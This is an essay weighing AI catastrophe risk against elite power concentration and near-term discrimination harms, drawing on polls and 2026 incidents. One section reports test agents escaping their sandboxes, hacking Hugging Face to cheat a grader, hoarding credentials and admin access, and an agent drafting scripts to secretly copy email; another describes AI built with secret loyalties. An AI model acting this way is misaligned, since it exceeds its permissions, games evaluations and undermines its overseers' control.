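*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an earlier survey in which 120 AI experts and 400 registered US voters rated the likelihood and impact of 18 risks separately. Both groups rated existential risks as less likely than economic or ethical ones but more damaging, and voters gave higher ratings than experts for both likelihood and impact. The researchers had invited about 8,000 experts, so the 120 who took part may not be typical. They recommended balancing effort across all types of risk. That policy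 is sensible, but the ratings can't establish it, because the impact scale has a maximum, which limits how much worse respondents could rate an existential catastrophe than a lesser harm.

### What the 2026 incidents change

Critics have long called takeover scenarios speculative. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, agents escaped their isolated environments, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 had attacked Hugging Face (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026).

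The agents were mainly trying to cheat on the test, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most already had the correct answers but carried on because they believed the grading program would require more. The break-in did not improve their scores. One agent described the attack in its written reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and collected passwords and access for the group. Before OpenAI began stopping the test runs on 19 July, agents had also gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. The episode did not affect OpenAI's customer data. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several earlier warning signs.

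In July of the same year, Anthropic said that three of its models had hacked into three organisations during tests, according to The Korea Times' *AI industry debate* (2026). In November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reported the disclosure along with computer scientist Stuart Russell's warning that significant losses of control are already happening.

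Agents have now abandoned their assigned tasks, cooperated without instructions, continued after noting that they lacked permission, and gone undetected for days. Before July, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that they would do these things. Agents that gather access because it might be useful later also fit, on a small scale, safety researchers' old prediction that systems with many different goals would find it useful to acquire power.

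Extinction would require much more than an escape. The agents would have to survive determined efforts to shut them down, then acquire and use the means to kill everyone. Suppose that in 2025 somebody put the chance of a serious escape at 20%, the chance that escaped agents resist shutdown at 10%, and the chance that they then kill everyone at 5%. The overall probability is 0.1%. If the July incident raises the chance of an escape to 90% and leaves the other two unchanged, the total more than quadruples, but only to 0.45%. The incidents provide little evidence about those later steps. In February 2026, before the incidents, the International AI Safety Report judged that current systems lacked the ability that could enable a loss of control, as The Korea Times noted. One contributor to an MIT Technology Review analysis still saw no realistic route from present capabilities to killing everyone,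 according to BusinessToday's *Could AI really kill us all?*.

Blaming people for the incidents doesn't make the risk smaller, because carelessness by those in charge is one way a larger disaster could start. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism, and the L.A. Times columnist blames the human handlers, who encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. Both have a point, because OpenAI ran the tests with reduced safeguards.

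Amodei has warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*. That would be a catastrophe by the Delphi panel's definition even if nobody died. The same article describes a false alarm. After outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator in November, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin repeated a contact's theory that superintelligence might be responsible. The outages were later attributed to a capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

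### Who would die in a disaster

Past pandemics support the claim that disasters harm poor and marginalised people most, so concern for the worst off is also a reason to prevent catastrophes. In a 2006 study in The Lancet, Christopher Murray and colleagues found that death rates in the 1918 to 1920 influenza pandemic varied more than thirtyfold between places, and that income explained much of the difference. They estimated that a similar virus in 2004 would have killed about 62 million people, 96% of them in developing countries. In the United States in 2020, Black people died of Covid-19 at about twice the rate of white people of the same age.

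A pathogen designed with AI would probably also kill poor people at higher rates. A long failure of banks or power grids would be hardest on people with no savings and no way to leave. The argument from unequal death rates applies only to disasters that leave survivors, since extinction would kill rich and poor alike. It also supports remedies unrelated to AI safety, such as clinics and cash aid, which would protect poor people in almost any disaster.

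Some advocates campaign on both near-term harms and catastrophic risk. Sneha Revanur, an Indian American activist, founded the youth organisation Encode Justice in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose a California ballot measure that would have replaced cash bail with algorithmic risk scores. Four years later the organisation co-sponsored SB 1047, a state bill meant to prevent catastrophic harm from the largest AI models, but the governor vetoed the bill. Her work shows that a campaigner against biased algorithms can also take catastrophe seriously, but it isn't evidence of how many other people in any affected group would agree.

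### Can anyone trust the probabilities?

Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technologies at the research organisation RAND, says that forecasts of extinction from AI are "better understood as prophecies", because each relies on untestable assumptions. He and his colleagues examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate changes to the climate as possible causes of extinction. They concluded that extinction "cannot be ruled out" but that anyone trying to cause it would face significant constraints, the L.A. Times reported.

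The available estimates support his complaint. For the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Kestin and Soares give a mean of 16.2%, about three times the median, because some researchers gave much higher numbers. They also polled 89 people before and after an hour-long event at Harvard where Soares presented the case for expecting extinction. The median estimate rose from 50% to 70%, and the mean rose by about six points. Among people who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. Estimates that change this much after one talk probably reflect attitudes more than knowledge.

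Public figures' estimates are hard to compare because they cover different outcomes. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction over the next decade above 10%. Amodei's 25% was his estimate of the chance that things will go "really, really badly", which could include outcomes much milder than extinction.

Supporters of the catastrophe argument reply that people still have to choose between the programmes even if they refuse to estimate the chance of extinction. In the worked example without weighting, choosing the audits makes sense only if that chance is below 1 in 4,000, assuming that the other programme removes a hundredth of the risk. A sceptic who says nobody can know the probability can't consistently be confident that it is that low. This is a good reply to people who treat an unknown risk as zero, but it doesn't establish that the catastrophe programme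 is better, because the one-hundredth reduction is also a guess.

Critics also distrust the forecasters' motives, because a company that calls its product dangerous is advertising how powerful it is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of speakers' arguments about AI risk, also records the suspicion that people can use fear of doom to control regulation. BusinessToday gives the usual answer, that warning people one's own product could cause a catastrophe is not an obvious marketing strategy. Anthropic's leaked share prospectus reportedly warns of "existential risks to humanity", but this is weak evidence of what the company's managers believe, because companies list all sorts of dangers in prospectuses to protect themselves from lawsuits.

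Better evidence comes from people outside the companies. Many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement were independent of the industry, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out, and only 9 of the 227 Delphi experts who named a type of employer worked for a leading AI company. But outsiders can also have interests. Soares, for example, runs an institute dedicated to this danger and was promoting a book about it.

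### Tiny chances of vast stakes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described an unarmed mugger who claims magical powers and promises his victim an enormous number of extra days of happy life in exchange for his wallet. The victim doesn't believe him, but however small a chance he gives the story, the mugger can name a reward large enough to make paying look worthwhile. Critics suspect that arguments about extinction work the same way, particularly when they count trillions of people who might live in the future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that expected-loss calculations cannot assign an agreed value to humanity's future.

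A 1% risk isn't tiny. Homeowners insure against fires that are less likely than that in any given year, and the worked example counted only people alive today. But the foundation's programme would change the chance of extinction by only 1 in 10,000. Seat belts also make a small difference on each journey, but they reliably save lives over millions of journeys, whereas the programme has a 99.99% chance of making no difference to whether humanity survives. A funder who multiplies probabilities by outcomes should support it anyway, while one who wants to be reasonably sure of helping somebody should choose the audits. Philosophers disagree about which attitude is rational, and better data on AI wouldn't settle the disagreement.

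Someone who accepts the multiplication won't necessarily put AI first. *Why They Disagree* found five speakers who considered threats such as nuclear weapons, climate change and engineered pathogens more credible than an AI takeover, and the same multiplication could rank one of those threats higher. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) notes that if the arguments for extinction risk from AI turn out to be weak, the case for spending on poverty, global health and AI's immediate harms becomes relatively stronger.

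## The case that human elites are the main danger

The simplest reason to fear the people who own or command AI more than AI acting alone is that a power grab requires only systems that obey the wrong people, whereas an AI takeover requires systems that act against human wishes. Ambitious people have seized countries many times, but there is no precedent for a machine doing so.

### Owners, governments and plotters

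People who share this fear have different elites in mind, but many worry about wealth and the influence it buys. When a company replaces paid workers with software, much of the saving goes to its owners, who can spend some of it on politics. The investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 US midterm campaign to elect AI-friendly candidates and lobby for light regulation, according to Birnbaum's *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (2026). Such spending is legal and other industries do it too, so people can hold this version of the fear without believing in a conspiracy.

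Others fear governments. East Germany's secret police needed about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 informants to watch a country of 16 million. Facial recognition and software that reads private messages could do much of that work with far fewer people. In Xinjiang, Chinese police have used a data platform to pick out Uyghurs and other Muslims for questioning or detention. Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered the platform's app in 2019 and found that the system flagged people for using too much electricity. But the region also hired tens of thousands of extra police, so the software added to officers' work rather than replacing them.

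In the most drastic version, a small group takes full control of a state, using AI to do the work of the officers and officials whose help plotters have always needed.

Prominent figures on the left and the right share this fear. An October 2025 report on "Big Tech oligarchs" by Senator Bernie Sanders's staff estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. Steve Bannon, a close ally of President Trump, accuses technology billionaires of building a new feudalism. Both men have called for federal action on AI, as The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster* noted. Their worries extend beyond elites. Both want a ban on superintelligence, and in 2025 Bannon signed a statement calling for one.

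The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, warned in 2019 that AI would allow constant camera surveillance without a guard watching the screen. Gebru and her co-authors raised the concentration of power in their reply to the pause letter.

AI safety researchers have written the most detailed versions of the argument. In 2025 Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar published a report on AI-enabled coups for Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. Hadshar made a broader case in *Extreme power concentration*, written for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do the most good. The two works share an author, so they aren't independent support for each other. 80,000 Hours calls extreme power concentration one of the world's most pressing problems but ranks takeover by power-seeking AI first. The Delphi experts also put power centralisation near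 the top of their concerns, but not clearly ahead of dangerous AI capabilities. Many specialists take elite power very seriously, but fewer claim that it is the main danger.

### Why rulers need other people

The central argument starts from the fact that nobody can govern alone. Workers produce goods and pay taxes, officials carry out decisions, and soldiers and police enforce them. Any of these people can refuse. When Soviet hardliners tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

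People with very little power can refuse too. In December 1955 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, who made up most of the city's bus passengers, stopped riding its segregated buses. A court ruling ended the segregation a year later, but in the meantime the boycott hurt the bus company, which needed their fares.

Anyone who runs a very large organization has to convince many people that its work is good, or at least acceptable. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. AI could weaken this check because it might replace many kinds of work at once. The spinning jenny put hand spinners out of work, but mill owners still needed weavers, clerks and constables. Hadshar argues that an AI workforce would remove the need to convince workers.

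AI could make a coup much easier by replacing people who might refuse to take part. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a coup needs 50 officers, and each has a 90% chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. If AI does the work of 45 of them, the plotters need only five officers, and the chance that all five agree is 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

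The example overstates how well the human check works today, because officers don't decide independently. They watch one another and tend to join whichever side seems to be winning. Hadshar points out that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading the rest of the army not to intervene.

The argument also applies to money. A government has a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated, because they then produce more and pay more tax. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would largely disappear, even if elections continued. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine made a similar argument in 2025 and called the problem an "intelligence curse", after the resource curse of countries whose rulers live on oil revenue and neglect their citizens. Norway has plenty of oil and is still a democracy, probably because its institutions were strong before the oil money arrived.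 Other countries with strong institutions might also cope with an economy that runs on AI.

Pensioners are a harder case for the argument. Rich democracies don't need retired people's labour but spend heavily on them anyway, because they vote. But votes matter only if officials carry out the result and soldiers refuse to overturn it. Democracy might therefore survive mass unemployment alone, as long as people still staffed the army and the civil service. On this argument, automating soldiers and officials seems more dangerous than automating office work, although public debate is mostly about jobs.

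### From obedient machines to a captured state

Hadshar describes three ways someone could gain control of enough military AI to stage a coup. Developers might train the systems to obey a head of state even when the orders are illegal. Someone inside an AI company might build in a secret loyalty, so that a system passes its tests but later obeys a person or group its users don't know about. A company or country with far better hacking tools might take over or disable many military systems at once. The Forethought report discusses much of the same material and also stresses what a few people could do if they alone had access to the most capable AI.

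None of this is possible with today's armies, which still need people to do most of the fighting, repairs and supply. But commercial AI is already used in war, and Birnbaum mentions reports that the Pentagon used Anthropic's technology in operations in Venezuela and Iran. That is a long way from replacing soldiers. Hadshar hopes armies will be careful with autonomous weapons, but she worries that rivalry between states would make them rush.

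In Hadshar's fictional scenario, AI company executives gain power without a coup. In 2029 a company called Apex AI automates AI research. The US government, afraid of China, merges the country's AI projects under one council and gives Apex three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, the council's AI systems, which run on Apex technology, forecast economic disaster, and the proposal fails. By 2035 the two companies' executives control most of what the council reads, and they steer its decisions through thousands of small recommendations.

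A story with so many steps is unlikely to come true in detail, but it shows why an outside observer might never find a moment to object, because the council keeps meeting and each decision comes with a respectable reason.

The severity of the outcome would depend on who held power and whether anyone could remove them. The Khmer Rouge killed about a quarter of Cambodia's population between 1975 and 1979, and their rule ended when Vietnam invaded. Other dictatorships have ended when the dictator died or his soldiers deserted him. Hadshar argues that a regime run by AI could avoid all of these endings. A single global power would have no foreign enemies, AI systems could pursue a ruler's aims after his death, and strikes and uprisings would achieve little if machines did all the work and fighting.

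A permanent tyranny would be an existential catastrophe even if everyone survived, because humanity would have lost its prospects for good. The risk from elite power can therefore be comparable to the risk of AI takeover in severity as well as in likelihood. An ordinary dictatorship, or an economy that three companies dominate for twenty years, would be much less severe.

Hadshar also considers more hopeful possibilities. AI might create so much wealth that even powerless people live well, and rulers who felt completely safe would have less reason to torture dissidents. She doesn't find these arguments compelling, and the second weakens the first, because rulers who felt completely safe would also have less reason to share the wealth.

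### A familiar danger for policed groups

Some groups know from experience that officials can misuse a new tool against them. In 1942 the US Census Bureau supplied neighbourhood figures that helped the army round up Japanese Americans for internment. The FBI bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself. After 2001 the New York police mapped Muslim neighbourhoods and sent informants into mosques. In 2016 the ACLU revealed that a company called Geofeedia had marketed a program to police for tracking protests through social media, including protests over police killings of Black men.

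In all these cases the tools worked as their users intended, and the harm came from the users. A Black or Muslim American who hears a warning about police with much better software can compare it with things that happened to relatives or neighbours, whereas AI takeover has no such precedent.

This history also complicates the argument from dependence. Slaveholders depended completely on the people they enslaved, and they responded to that dependence with violence. Most of the police who enforced segregation followed orders. Reluctant soldiers and officials have protected majorities better than minorities, so a minority might reasonably expect less from that protection. But it might also fear machines more, since some human officers do hesitate.

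All of this explains why the fear would be familiar to people in these groups, but few surveys have measured whether they rank it above other dangers.

### What "humans using AI" measures

Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, asked Americans which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and autonomous agents for 33%, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that there would be no harm. In the same poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none.

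A CBS News/YouGov poll that month had similar results. According to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, most Americans worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Since a majority held each worry, some people must have held both. The forced choice in Quinnipiac's poll could not show that overlap, although 73% of its respondents were also concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

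Neither poll measured fear of elites. "Humans" includes scammers, terrorists, hackers and foreign armies as well as billionaires and presidents, and Quinnipiac didn't ask which humans people meant. Fear of elites would tie with fear of autonomous agents in its results if about 63% of those who chose humans (33 ÷ 52) had elites in mind. If half of them did, elites would get 26%, compared with 33% for agents.

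A smaller study measured some of these fears separately. In October 2025, 403 people in the United States rated 16 concerns about AI from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"), as Travis M. reports in *Study Report* for the website Clearer Thinking. The table shows how the relevant concerns ranked by average rating.

| Place | Concern |
|---|---|
| 1 | Misinformation |
| 2 | Scams and manipulation of individuals |
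| 3 | Authoritarian control |
| 4 | Job losses |
| 5 | Concentration of power |
| 7 | Giving more and more control to AI |
| 10 | Bias and discrimination |
| 11 | Inequality |
| 13 | Superintelligence |

Authoritarian control ranked clearly above everything from fifth place down, including superintelligence. The order lower in the list is less certain because many margins of error overlap. Scams also ranked high, which supports the suspicion about Quinnipiac's question, since someone who fears phone scams that use cloned voices would also have to answer "humans".

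About half of the participants read a longer description of the superintelligence item, which mentioned that one person in control of a superintelligence might control the entire world, so a high rating from them could reflect fear of the superintelligence, of whoever controls it, or of both. The longer descriptions raised ratings by only 0.14 points on average, which could be chance, so the wording probably didn't change the ranking much.

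People who worried about one of the 16 dangers also tended to worry about the rest, with an average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of dangers. The participants don't seem to split into one group that fears elites and another that fears machines.

Low trust in company leaders is just as hard to interpret. One person may distrust them for wanting power, and another for being careless with systems that could escape. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times covered, 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, a worry that fits either reason.

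A May 2026 poll addressed the fear of elites more directly by asking about AI companies' motives. CBS News (2026) found that 78% of Americans thought the companies were encouraging the use of AI to "give themselves more power". But 71% also thought the companies wanted scientific and medical advances, so many people saw both good and bad motives. Someone can also believe a company wants power without considering it the greatest danger.

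Attitudes to government are mixed too. CBS News (2026) reported that two-thirds of respondents in the May poll doubted that government policy would make sure AI is used appropriately. Yet in March, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 45% supported military surveillance with AI for security purposes and 44% opposed it. Opposition was stronger, at 51% to 36%, to the military using AI to select targets. YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US military uses tools* (2026) covers an Economist/YouGov poll from the same month, which found more support than opposition for limits on the military's use of AI. Some people who distrust AI executives apparently still want them to be able to limit how the military uses AI.

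### Income, race and party

Polls don't show poorer people expressing more fear of elites, as we would expect if that fear came mainly from having little money. In the Clearer Thinking study, neither household income nor social class predicted how worried people were about AI overall. In an ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos poll published in October 2026, 54% of Americans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality, with similar majorities across income levels, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

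An older poll pointed the other way. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported in December 2025 that 49% of voters earning $50,000 or more expected AI to widen income inequality over the next five years, compared with 37% of those earning less. One poll's question was about a risk and the other's was about a forecast. Both were about income inequality, which a person could expect without expecting anyone to seize power.

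The May CBS poll breaks down one relevant question by race. White respondents were the most likely to say that AI companies wanted more power for themselves, at 80%, compared with 73% of Hispanic and 71% of Black respondents. The margin of error on the difference between Black and white respondents is nearly 9 points, given the weighting CBS News describes and a sample of only about 250 Black respondents, so the nine-point gap is only just larger than chance would easily produce.

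The result doesn't support the idea that Black Americans suspect AI companies more than white Americans do. But the question was about companies, and the history of surveillance would give people more reason to suspect police and governments. The Clearer Thinking study covered authoritarian control but didn't include race among the traits it analysed.

Party makes less difference to this fear than to some others. In the May poll, 83% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans said the companies wanted more power. The gap was much wider on inequality in the October poll, where 66% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans saw a high risk. More conservative participants in the Clearer Thinking study were somewhat less worried about inequality and discrimination, but not noticeably less worried about authoritarian control or concentrated power. A campaign against concentrated power could probably attract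 more Republicans than one against inequality, which may help explain why Sanders and Bannon sometimes sound alike.

### Can competition and law prevent it?

Sceptics can reply that power is still widely spread and that many forces keep it that way. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1%. Several companies compete to build the best AI, and as long as they do, customers get better systems and no single owner can dictate terms. Voters, courts and journalists would resist a power grab, as would most rich and powerful people, who would lose out if someone else took control. Hadshar takes these points seriously and doesn't consider extreme concentration of power inevitable.

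Her main reply on competition is that it could end suddenly. If one company automated AI research first, its systems might improve their successors so quickly that nobody else could catch up. The faster the company grew, the less time legislators would have to respond. Suppose it starts with 1% of the world's income and its income grows 30% a year relative to everyone else's. It would need about 17 and a half years to reach half of the total, a period that would include several elections. If its relative income doubled every year, it would need less than seven years.

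The idea that one company could outgrow the world is among the most speculative parts of Hadshar's argument. No company has sustained growth like that from such a large base, and rivals might copy the company's methods or hire its staff. Hadshar accepts that a burst of self-improvement might never happen or might not last.

Competition is also a weaker safeguard than it appears, even if it lasts. If five rival companies all sold systems that replace clerks, their rivalry would affect which owners got rich but would not restore the clerks' bargaining power. A competitive market also does not restrain a president who buys obedient drones from the cheapest supplier.

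The law can restrain both, but slowly. The US government sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020, and the judge didn't decide on remedies until September 2025, when he declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser. AI companies change much faster, and their owners spend money to keep regulation light. President Trump responded to their leaders' warnings by meeting several of them at the White House in September 2026 and announcing that they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH. But Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans want AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and politicians who ignore a majority that large take a risk while elections still matter.

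Several remedies would help against more than one kind of elite. Developers could train AI systems to refuse illegal orders from anyone, which would restore something like the soldier's power to refuse. Companies could share their best systems with Congress and auditors, and legislators could protect employees who report a plot. Hadshar reports that only a few dozen people were working on the problem, and that in September 2025 she knew of only one public round of grants, worth $4 million.

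Other remedies limit one elite's power at the risk of increasing another's. Stricter government oversight of AI companies makes it harder for their executives to seize power, but it may also give officials the control they would need to seize power themselves. People who mainly fear Andreessen and Brockman will therefore want a stronger regulator, while those more worried about the president will want to keep AI out of government hands. When Fox News asked voters who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president.

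## How people from groups harmed by discrimination rank the risks

Meredith Whittaker argued that Black people, women and disabled people suffer most from AI's present harms. Whether they also consider those harms more important than a future catastrophe is a separate question of opinion, which surveys can test.

The claim that people from groups harmed by discrimination prioritize discrimination by AI can mean that they rate it as a bigger problem than other people do, or that they rate it above catastrophic risk. A survey can support one of these claims without supporting the other. Suppose Black respondents rated their concern about AI discrimination and AI takeover at 9 out of 10 each, while white respondents rated both at 6. Black respondents would be much more concerned about discrimination than white respondents, but no more concerned about it than about AI takeover.

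### Three statements about AI

The most direct comparison by race comes from *Pulse*, a survey of 4,890 US adults that the think tank Rethink Priorities ran between July and September 2024. Respondents said how much they agreed with three statements. The "AI risk" statement was that advanced AI could become a significant danger to humanity, and that this calls for research, regulation or even a pause. The "AI ethics" statement was that ethical problems such as biased algorithms and privacy violations should get more attention than speculative harms. The "acceleration" statement was that companies should develop AI as fast as possible for its benefits rather than worry about risks.

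Americans as a whole agreed most with the risk statement, agreed somewhat less with the ethics statement, and tended to disagree with acceleration. Support for the ethics statement was about the same in every racial group, though Rethink Priorities pointed out that one might have expected more from groups that face a greater risk of bias. White adults were the only group that reliably agreed more with the risk statement than with the ethics statement.

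On this evidence, minority respondents don't care more than white respondents about the problems that AI ethics researchers study, and Rethink Priorities doesn't report that any racial group reliably put the ethics statement first. The difference between white adults and everyone else could still mean that minority respondents give near-term harms slightly higher priority relative to catastrophe. But if all groups supported the ethics statement equally and only white adults clearly preferred the risk statement, the most likely reason is that white adults were more alarmed about danger to humanity, not that Black adults were more worried about bias.

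Even that difference may come from the size of the samples. Rethink Priorities estimated the chance that a randomly chosen adult rates one statement above another, where 50% means no preference. The sample matched the population by race, so it must have included roughly 600 Black respondents and perhaps 3,000 white ones. If the margin of error was 2 points for white adults, it would be about 4.5 points for Black adults, because there were a fifth as many of them. If the true chance of preferring the risk statement was 53% in both groups, only the result for white adults would count as reliable, even though the two groups had identical opinions.

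The wording is a bigger problem. Agreeing with the ethics statement is supposed to mean wanting more focus on bias and less on speculative dangers. If people had taken this comparison seriously, those who agreed with the ethics statement should have tended to reject the risk statement, but they tended to accept it. The correlation between the two was 0.49, where 1 means that people rank in the same order on both statements, 0 means no connection, and −1 means that they rank in opposite order.

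Some respondents may have agreed with whatever statement they were shown, but that can't fully explain the result, because agreement with the acceleration statement correlated negatively with agreement with the risk statement (−0.34) and the ethics statement (−0.18). More probably, many respondents read the ethics statement as "bias and privacy matter" and paid little attention to the words about speculative harms. If so, their agreement shows that they care about bias, but it gives almost no evidence about whether they rank it above takeover.

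*Pulse* also has the usual weaknesses of a panel that people join by choice. Rethink Priorities used a statistical model to adjust the results to the US population. Such models make estimates for small groups more stable by using data from the rest of the sample, which can make groups look slightly more alike than they are. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funded AI safety work, paid for *Pulse*, but the results didn't especially favor that cause. When respondents rated ten issues for importance, AI risk ranked in the bottom half, below traditional causes such as cancer research and civil rights.

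### A change of wording

A second wave, between February and April 2025, partly fixed the problem with the ethics statement. About 2,800 people rated the statements from −3 (strongest disagreement) to +3 (strongest agreement). Half saw the old ethics statement, and half saw a plain one that expressed concern about biased algorithms and privacy without mentioning speculative harms. Rethink Priorities reported these averages for the whole population.

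| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| Ethics, with no comparison | 1.4 |
| AI poses significant danger | 1.2 |
| Ethics over speculative harms | 1.0 |
| AI acceleration | −0.3 |

The plain version of the ethics statement scored 0.2 points higher than the danger statement, and the comparative version scored 0.2 points lower. An advocate for either cause could therefore pick the version that puts it ahead. People who agreed with the plain version were also more likely to agree that AI is dangerous. Rethink Priorities concluded that the public worries about both kinds of harm, whereas specialists have sometimes disparaged each other's work.

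The plain version would be better for comparing racial groups, but only about 1,400 respondents saw it, of whom perhaps 170 were Black. If individual ratings typically differ from the average by about 1.5 points, the margin of error on an average of 170 ratings is about 0.23. A gap of 0.2 between ethics and danger, as in the whole population, would be impossible to distinguish from a tie.

Rethink Priorities emphasised differences by age, party and sex. Older people, Democrats and women agreed more with the statements about both kinds of risk. Asian Americans and people aged 18 to 24 were the only groups that, on average, slightly favoured acceleration. The results by race are unclear for a separate question about everyday worry, because the summary lists white adults among the more worried groups, while the main text lists non-white adults instead. Rethink Priorities planned a third wave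 of the survey for later in 2025.

### Police cameras, benefits and chatbots

Questions about particular uses of AI show much clearer differences between groups. For *How do people feel about AI?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in the United Kingdom in October and November 2024. The sample came from a randomly recruited panel, and 62% of those invited took part. Respondents rated how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI.

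Facial recognition in policing concerned 57% of Black respondents and 52% of Asian respondents, compared with 39% of the public. The survey included only 198 Black respondents, but an 18-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. Between 61% and 66% of Black and Asian respondents worried about false accusations, compared with 54% of the public; the range reflects different figures in different parts of the report. Using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare benefits concerned 71% of Black respondents and 59% of the public.

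These answers fit what happened to Robert Williams and Porcha Woodruff in Detroit. People seem to worry more about a tool when they can see how it might be used against them. But the same respondents were more positive than average about other uses of AI. Four in five Black and Asian respondents considered large language models such as ChatGPT beneficial, against 63% of the public. They were also more likely to see benefits in driverless cars, robotic care assistants and mental health chatbots.

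The institute's press release, *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort with AI*, left out this second half. It described "underrepresented populations reporting more concern and perceiving AI as less beneficial". That fairly describes the answers about facial recognition, and the answers from people on low incomes about nearly every use of AI. For Black and Asian respondents, it is wrong on half of the eight uses.

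The Ada Lovelace Institute found that people on low incomes were more likely than richer people to feel that their concerns about a technology outweighed its benefits, even after allowing for age, sex, education, digital skills and awareness of each technology. Of those on low incomes, 48% thought care robots could be beneficial, compared with 55% of the public, and 68% were uncomfortable with AI making decisions about their lives, compared with 63%. Yet they were slightly less concerned than average about large language models. The institute suggested that they might fear unfair decisions about loans or welfare benefits, but the survey didn't test this. The American study by Clearer Thinking found no link between income and overall worry.

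The British results support the first version of the claim for two tools, since Black people worry more than others about police cameras and automated benefits decisions. The results can't support the second version, because extinction and AI takeover weren't among the eight uses. A Black Londoner who worries about face matching might worry even more about losing control of AI, or might never have thought about it.

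### Who is negative about AI in general

Surveys about AI as a whole provide even less evidence of how people rank its risks, but they do test the common assumption that people who have suffered discrimination dislike AI more than others do. *Marginalized Americans are highly skeptical of artificial intelligence* (University of Michigan School of Information, 2025) describes a survey of 742 people about AI's effects on their lives and work. Nonbinary and transgender participants were the most negative. Women were less positive than men, and disabled people were also more negative, particularly those who were neurodivergent or had mental health conditions.

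Black participants were more positive about AI than white participants, so the headline about sceptical "marginalized Americans" applies to only some marginalised groups. The press release also lists harms that might explain distrust, including predictive policing, in which software uses past records to direct officers to places or people. Civil rights groups have objected to it largely because of its effect on Black neighbourhoods. If knowledge of such harms were the main influence on people's general opinion of AI, Black participants should have been among the most negative.

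The Black respondents' answers resemble results in other surveys. In *Pulse*, white adults were more hostile to acceleration than Black, Hispanic or Asian adults, and in the May CBS poll they were the most suspicious of AI companies' motives. In the British survey, Black and Asian respondents were more enthusiastic about chatbots than the population as a whole.

People who face discrimination have some reason to prefer automated decisions, because the officials who would otherwise decide are rarely free of bias. A loan applicant who has met prejudiced loan officers may prefer to take a chance on software. In the Ada Lovelace Institute survey, 44% of the public named a lower risk of discrimination as a benefit of using AI to assess loans. The figure isn't broken down by race and doesn't show that the software is fairer, but it does show that people can associate AI with less discrimination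 as well as more.

Women's answers are more consistent. In the first wave of *Pulse*, women agreed more than men with both the risk statement and the ethics statement. In AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs*, a June 2026 poll of likely voters, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited about AI. Women seem to be more worried about AI altogether, and none of this suggests that women in general care about bias at the expense of catastrophe.

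National polls also don't show how people rank the risks. Pew Research Center (2025) found in June 2025 that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 10% were more excited than concerned, and 38% felt both equally. The share who were more concerned was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then rose to 52% in 2023 and stayed near that level. The question didn't ask about specific dangers, so someone who fears a wrongful arrest and someone who fears extinction would both give the same answer.

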